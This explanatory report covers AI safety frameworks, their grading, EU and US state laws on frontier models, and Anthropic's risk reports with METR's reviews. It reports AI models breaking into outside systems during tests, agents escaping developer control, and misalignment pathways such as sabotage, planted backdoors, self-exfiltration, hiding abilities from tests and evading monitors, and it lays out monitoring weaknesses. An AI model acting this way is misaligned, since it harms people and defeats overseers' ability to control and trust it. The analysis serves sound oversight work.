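The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published its index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could choose how to weight the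 indicators within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Grade for framework | Overall score | Reviewers' main criticisms of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 2.66 | Retreated from its promise to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
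| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Unclear who decides; no audit |
| Meta | C− | 1.32 | Narrow range of risks; undisclosed thresholds; no board power over deployment |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | No defined decision maker, audit or oversight body |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No published framework |

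Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did slightly better than the other companies without frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams. The complaint about Meta's thresholds seems a little harsh, since its framework includes some example numbers. xAI's grade predates its June framework, but the criticism still applies because the new version does not name a decision maker either.

Anthropic's grade is harder to interpret. One reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet it still came top. The reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, with the clearest definitions, thresholds and accountability. The grade combines how detailed a framework is with how tightly it binds the company, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean the company is tightly bound.

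Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's study, but the two assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI's indicators leave out something important, both assessments will probably miss it.

### What the scores leave out

Both assessments of frameworks measure what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may not do what it has documented. A company could also do excellent safety work and score zero because it promised none of it. Reviewers gave OpenAI its C+ on evidence from before its models broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in did not change the text of the framework they had graded.

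Other parts of the Future of Life Institute's index do cover conduct, including the tests companies run, their use of outside testers, and harm their products may have caused. These grades are more relevant to whether a company is acting safely, but they have a similar weakness. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose, cannot check individual claims, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights because companies rarely publish this information. The overall score also includes some matters of opinion, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

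Averages are a poor guide to safety because a strong score in one area can make up for a weak one in another, whereas a single false sub-claim can invalidate an entire safety case. The company in the bioweapons example might get a respectable grade for a superb red team and a generous whistleblower policy even if it left its weights unprotected, and a thief could then remove every safeguard. Similarly, a company could score well for governance without giving anyone outside its management the power to refuse a release.

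## Which of these promises can be enforced, and by whom?

Governments can now enforce some of the promises AI companies make about safety documents. The European Union can fine a developer that fails to assess and reduce the severe risks of its models, and California can fine one that breaks its own published framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. None of these laws requires a safety case. The nearest equivalent is a report under the EU's code of practice, in which a developer must justify its view that a model's risks are acceptable.

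Many of the promises in the company policies described above are still voluntary, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with the law.

### Voluntary promises

Signatories to the Seoul commitments face no penalty for breaking them, and a company's own policy is usually no more binding. If Anthropic published its next Risk Report two months late, the delay alone would probably break no law. Anthropic could also change the deadline, just as in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. Breaking such a promise mainly damages a company's reputation and the trust of its staff and customers.

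Lying about a voluntary promise is riskier than breaking it. A company that falsely tells the public it has written a safety case may be breaking consumer protection law. But a prosecutor would have to prove the statement was misleading, which is usually harder than proving that a required document is missing.

Officials can also bargain for a binding promise when a company needs their consent, though few companies will. OpenAI needed California's consent to restructure in 2025. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

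### The EU's Safety and Security Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test and secure their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's main document for each model is the Safety and Security Model Report.

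In this report, a developer describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the work of any outside evaluators. The developer must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead.

The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve either version.

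The developer must also keep the report up to date. OpenAI says it will revise a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the report's justification. It says it will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

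The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. A company could therefore submit a careful argument to the AI Office but publish only a few paragraphs of conclusions.

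Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on Model Reports. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, but it could give one to the AI Office, as the Code requires, without publishing the full text.

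Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose these fines for breaches of the Act, including a refusal to supply information, but not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

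### How close the Model Report comes to a safety case

A Model Report has all four parts of a safety case in some form. The top claim is that the systemic risks are acceptable, the justification is the argument, and the test results are the evidence. The conditions that would invalidate the justification help define the scope. The company in the bioweapons example might write that its justification no longer holds if someone steals the weights, or if a new jailbreak halves the time needed to extract dangerous help.

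The evidence may be better than in many voluntary documents, because signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already on the market that has been through the process, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. In its public summary, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

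The top claim is weaker because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability. For example, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons matches the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then considers the tiers, the safeguards and "appropriate safety margins", but it sets no limit on expected harm, as in the older framework.

The Code also doesn't require a developer to break its justification into smaller claims and show how the evidence supports each one. A developer could submit a full safety case as its justification, but it could also submit a much looser argument and wait for the AI Office to object.

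Signatories to the Code agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement, but the AI Office can act against a bad decision afterwards. The Code is still a real improvement on the voluntary policies, because an outside body with legal powers receives the company's argument and can ask for the evidence behind it.

A developer does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report for a model it never puts on the EU market. If Anthropic keeps its strongest models for its own use during its pause on new releases, European regulators may not learn much about them through the Code.

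### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law concerns foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It covers models that give expert-level help with weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's or user's control.

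Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. (The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards instead.)

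More importantly, SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which can make a promise to write a safety case enforceable. Google, for example, promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to write one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. If that document were also Google's framework under SB 53, Google could be fined for releasing such a model without a safety case. A fine would be much less likely if Google used a separate document that left out the promise.

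A company may also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise, and some may promise less.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can publish all this in a system card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, which would now be unlawful for a model above the computing threshold. However, a developer only has to report its findings, not argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

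Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This requirement is firmer than Google's stated aim of telling governments about some unmitigated risks. However, the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

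California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's publication rules, forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact published documents for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

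The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to face it, that maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, although one company could commit several violations. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog's early accusation against OpenAI over a model release. The watchdog could publicise its complaint but could not ask a court to impose the penalty.

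The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known safety failure of SB 53's first year, also fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and later asked California to extend the law to models in training.

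*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for not requiring companies to withhold models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a company can report a high risk accurately, follow a permissive framework and still release the model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are broadly similar to California's law. In both states, large developers must publish safety frameworks, and only the state attorney general can enforce the rules. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, both laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

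| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

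New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even the larger fine for a repeated violation is small for these companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois copied New York's penalties and also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they are made in good faith.

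Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The duty to publish and implement a framework also begins in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois law will therefore add little pressure on companies to keep their commitments during its first year.

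Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the law's audit requirements. Auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts. They will assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The company must then publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

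A compliance audit could expose a company that quietly stops following its own rules, which outsiders currently struggle to detect. But the auditor would not have to decide whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test every model for bioweapons abilities, and the company uses a very easy test. The auditor could confirm that the company had followed its framework, whereas someone reviewing a safety case would have to ask whether the test justified the claim it was used to support.

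California is preparing for more AI audits but does not yet require frontier developers to have them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws the governor signed in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits.

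### Separate documents for compliance

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so it matters which document counts as that framework. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It keeps its Preparedness Framework separate. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

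OpenAI's two documents differ in both directions.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
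| Written judgement | Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report at High | Model Report and a justification of why the risks are acceptable |
| At the highest level of ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit rule to halt development |

The compliance document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger. It also requires OpenAI to record why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might fail. This duty comes from the EU Code, but OpenAI has put it in the document that California law requires the company to follow. California's attorney general might therefore be able to penalise OpenAI for skipping the justification, even though SB 53 doesn't require one.

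However, OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and it proposed safety cases for training four months after the compliance document. OpenAI could probably abandon both without breaking its California framework. Similarly, Anthropic's promises about Risk Reports and outside reviews are in its voluntary policy.

A company may not be able to escape its promises this easily. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI also refers readers of the compliance document to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. A prosecutor could make a decent argument that both documents count, but it is unclear whether a court would agree when the company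 has designated only one.

The ban on false statements is harder to avoid. It covers any material statement a developer makes, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI may be free to drop a voluntary safeguard, but it cannot legally claim that the safeguard is still in place.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its testing practices and the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing does this by endangering anyone with a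 computer connected to the internet.

SB 53 does not prevent this approach, since it leaves remedies under other laws intact. The older laws may also suit the case better because they do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. They also let the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

The suit could turn some voluntary promises into grounds for legal action. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts this, a company could be liable for misleading people about its safety practices even where no AI law required those practices. The state would still have to prove that the statements were misleading, and a company that promised little in public would be harder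 to sue on this ground.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards.

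The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The orders the state seeks to change OpenAI's practices probably matter most, because they could govern training and testing.

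Private groups have sued under the same law. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The plaintiffs are four nonprofits, which could not have sued for penalties under SB 53.

### What happens if a company skips a document?

Suppose the company in the bioweapons example has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and has signed the EU Code. It promises in its voluntary policy to finish a safety case before releasing the assistant, but in its separate compliance framework it promises only tests, safeguards and a written justification that the risks are acceptable. In March 2027, it releases the assistant in the United States and Europe without writing the safety case. It does write the shorter justification, send a Model Report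 to the AI Office and publish an accurate system card.

- **Under the voluntary policy**, the company has broken its word. Employees and journalists can complain, but the policy gives nobody the power to fine the company or withdraw the assistant.
- **In California**, it has probably complied with SB 53, because it followed its compliance framework and published the system card on time. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, or sue under the Unfair Competition Law if the company had used the promised safety case to reassure customers.
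- **In New York**, the attorney general would probably have no stronger case, since that law also centres on the published framework.
- **In Illinois**, the duty to have a framework has not yet begun. Even an auditor in 2028 would compare the company's conduct with its compliance framework, which doesn't mention a safety case.
- **In the EU**, the company does not need a safety case if its Model Report adequately justifies the risks. If the AI Office finds the justification weak, it can ask for more evidence or evaluate the assistant itself.

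If the company skips the shorter justification too, it breaks its California framework and could be fined up to $1 million. Its Model Report would also lack the central argument that the Code requires. If the Commission found that the company had also failed in its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce the risks, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million and restrict the assistant or have it withdrawn from the European market.

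If the company writes the justification but falsely states in its system card that it also completed the safety case, California could fine it up to $1 million for making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could avoid that fine by admitting that it skipped the safety case.

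## What do Anthropic's published risk reports argue, and what did outside reviewers say?

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. It rated this risk "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low". METR has reviewed several of the reports and mostly agreed with their conclusions, but found gaps in the arguments. When Anthropic published its February assessments, it did not know that an early version of one of the models had already broken into an outside system.

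### The reports in order

Anthropic published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 and described it as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. No model had yet crossed the threshold that required an affirmative case, so Anthropic could learn how hard such an argument was to write before any decision depended on it.

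Anthropic then began writing reports routinely because it expected future models to come close to the threshold, as it explained in a post quoted by the news site SOFX. This was a sensible precaution because an argument about a model's risks would exist even if Anthropic wrongly judged that the model was below the threshold.

These are the main documents so far, with the rating each gives to the risk from misalignment.

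| Date | Document | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot Sabotage Risk Report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage Risk Report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report under version 3 of the policy | Opus 4.6 and earlier models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Alignment Risk Update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
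| June 2026 | System card | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | System card | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 continued the series.

Anthropic corrected the April document within three days. An outside reader had objected that one sentence made the company sound too confident about solving future alignment problems. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that it meant only problems like those it had found in Mythos Preview. It also clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The first correction shows why it helps to publish these arguments.

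### The argument in the August 2026 report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers the dangers of misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part looks most like a safety case. In it, Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims, gives reasons for each, lists the limitations and reaches an overall rating.

Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if it can affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Honest mistakes and sloppy code do not count.

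Anthropic then considers eight ways a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely. It could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

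For these eight pathways, Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment. One is misalignment it already knows about. The others are unknown: "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would show up only in unusual ones. For each kind, the sum is

risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H the harm to expect if it does, and U the share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent.

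To see how this works, suppose there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and Anthropic would prevent half the harm. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.5 × H, or 0.005H. Now suppose the models are better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic thinks. Its tests would be less reassuring, so P might be 5%, and it would catch fewer problems, so U might be 90%. The risk is now 0.045H, nine times as high, because one mistake has raised two of the numbers. (These figures are invented.)

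In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition. Whether the risk is actually low depends on the eight claims.

| Claim | Main support | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be very good at evading oversight | Tests of whether they can reason, keep secrets and act without leaving evidence | Mostly measurement |
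| 2. Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm | Observed misbehaviour, which seems to come from trying too hard to finish tasks | Measured behaviour, judged motives |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned test models, the training process and alignment tests | Both |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment will do little harm | Similar evidence, held with less confidence | Mostly judgement |
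| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent the harm in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring, and the number of attempts a model would need | Both |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment | General reasoning about a worst case | Mostly judgement |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the risk well enough | Anthropic's own analysis of what could go wrong | Judgement |
| 8. The risk that someone made a model misaligned on purpose is low | The difficulty of doing so unnoticed, and the lack of motive | Mostly judgement |

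### How strong are the steps?

Claim 1 matters most because several of the other claims rely on a lack of evidence of misalignment, which supports them only if misaligned models would leave evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Claim 1 rests on test results, but a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them in those tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

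Anthropic's training errors have also weakened the evidence. This evidence relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. If training rewards or penalises this text, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this but has repeatedly failed. It estimated in August that the problem had affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and it thought the errors had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that one error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6.

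Claim 5 combines measurement with an assumption about how models would behave. Anthropic argues that a model would need to take many harmful actions to cause most kinds of catastrophe, that some of these would happen where the company was watching, and that it would notice at least one and respond. If it noticed one harmful action in twenty, it would have a 5% chance of catching a model that acted once and about a 99.4% chance of catching one that acted 100 times (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

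That is a good argument about slow sabotage, as long as each action has a separate chance of being noticed. If the monitoring misses one action for a reason that applies to all of them, 100 actions may be no easier to catch than one. The argument also doesn't work for irreversible harm that a single action could cause, such as a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argues separately that it would detect and contain such an escape, but thezvi finds that unconvincing.

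Anthropic has measured how well its monitoring works. An AI system checks records of what models have done, a second stage removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards some real problems, and in two of the tests it discarded most of them. A METR staff member looked for further weaknesses and found several, all less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about.

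Claim 7 has the weakest support. Anthropic can give good reasons why each of the eight pathways is unlikely, but those reasons don't cover dangers it did not think of. thezvi argues that ruling out a list of dangers is good evidence of general safety only if the company hadn't prepared for those particular dangers.

Anthropic's explanation of its overall rating also conflicts with claim 8. Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support "very low" and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. But it rates the risk from deliberate tampering in claim 8 as low, and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic also doesn't strictly define the ratings, so readers can't tell how much more risk "low" means than "very low". thezvi was inclined to call the risk "medium".

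The report includes a review in which Claude raises the concern that training may have taught models to do well on alignment tests without making them better aligned. This is a useful objection to Anthropic's assessment, but the review is not independent because one of the company's own models wrote it.

### What METR said about misalignment

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot sabotage risk report with METR, along with other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had redacted text that was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse its models, and it asked METR whether these redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). It also edited the report in response to the reviews.

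METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it questioned some of the arguments and evidence. It also had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that the process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it. METR expected the methods in the report to become inadequate once models could subvert the tests.

METR again saw the unredacted text of the Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could improve the report with more analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's main disagreements were that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the alignment assessment and that misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. The January break-in shows that the second concern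 was correct.

Anthropic responded with a revised version, which it gave to METR on 3 March. METR reviewed this version separately and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version (METR, 2026).

Reviewers had less information for the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of the misalignment section solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the reasoning was coherent, but not whether the monitoring records supported it. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft.

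METR has also published its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This avoids one weakness of the reviews of Anthropic's reports, where Anthropic chose which dangers to consider, but METR still needed the companies to take part.

### The dispute over automated research

METR and Anthropic have disagreed more about automated research. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions the survey evidence because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

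They also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might speed up research dangerously long before it could replace the company's scientists.

METR wrote two versions of this review as well, one of the report as it stood in April and one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It later recommended the first version to readers (METR, 2026). The report's argument was already partly out of date when METR published its review in May, because the report did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

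In August, Anthropic reported more measurements, including CoBench, a test in which models look for the root cause of problems that came up in the company's own work. Mythos 5 solved 50.3% of them and Model 2 solved 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That threshold is a judgement, as is the assumption that finding the cause of old problems is a good proxy for doing new research.

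Anthropic also believed that AI was speeding up the pace of its research progress, but by less than the doubling that its policy treats as a threshold. It described the doubling as an early warning of a much greater danger, in which the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in one year. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

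METR agreed in November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had given METR extensive non-public data besides the private report, so METR's disagreement about the threshold carries more weight than that of a reviewer without such access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

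Anthropic's share-offering filing five days later brought its position closer to METR's, but it doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the line.

### Estimating the risk from biological weapons

Anthropic gives numbers for one part of the risk from biological weapons, the chance that a well-resourced group creates and uses a new weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that each potential attacker makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that each attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the resulting weapon or releases it by accident.

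Multiplying the three inputs, all of which are judgements, gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten potential attackers. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. thezvi thinks the estimates are too low, particularly for accidents, given how often dangerous pathogens have escaped.

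Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse had also failed to cover some of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the models, because the system treated their conversations as internal use. Anthropic was mainly worried that there might be other mistakes like this. In the same part of the report, it changed its February rating from very low to low.

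In the bioweapons example, this kind of mistake would undermine the company's sub-claim about present strength. The red team might have measured the filters perfectly, but its result would not apply to conversations that never passed through them.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR staff with such ties.

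The objection about authority is hard to answer, since no decision has to wait for METR's reviews and they tend to come late. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not done so when the report was published.

The social ties are also a fair concern, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions as well as its methods. This suggests that METR is limited more by a lack of power and information than by a lack of candour.

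Anthropic has since improved METR's access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's embedded team has six members, with work computers and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which could reduce its dependence on METR.

### The break-ins as a test of the reports

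On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts after a similar incident at OpenAI. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, its staff found another group of tests with internet access, which included a fourth break-in.

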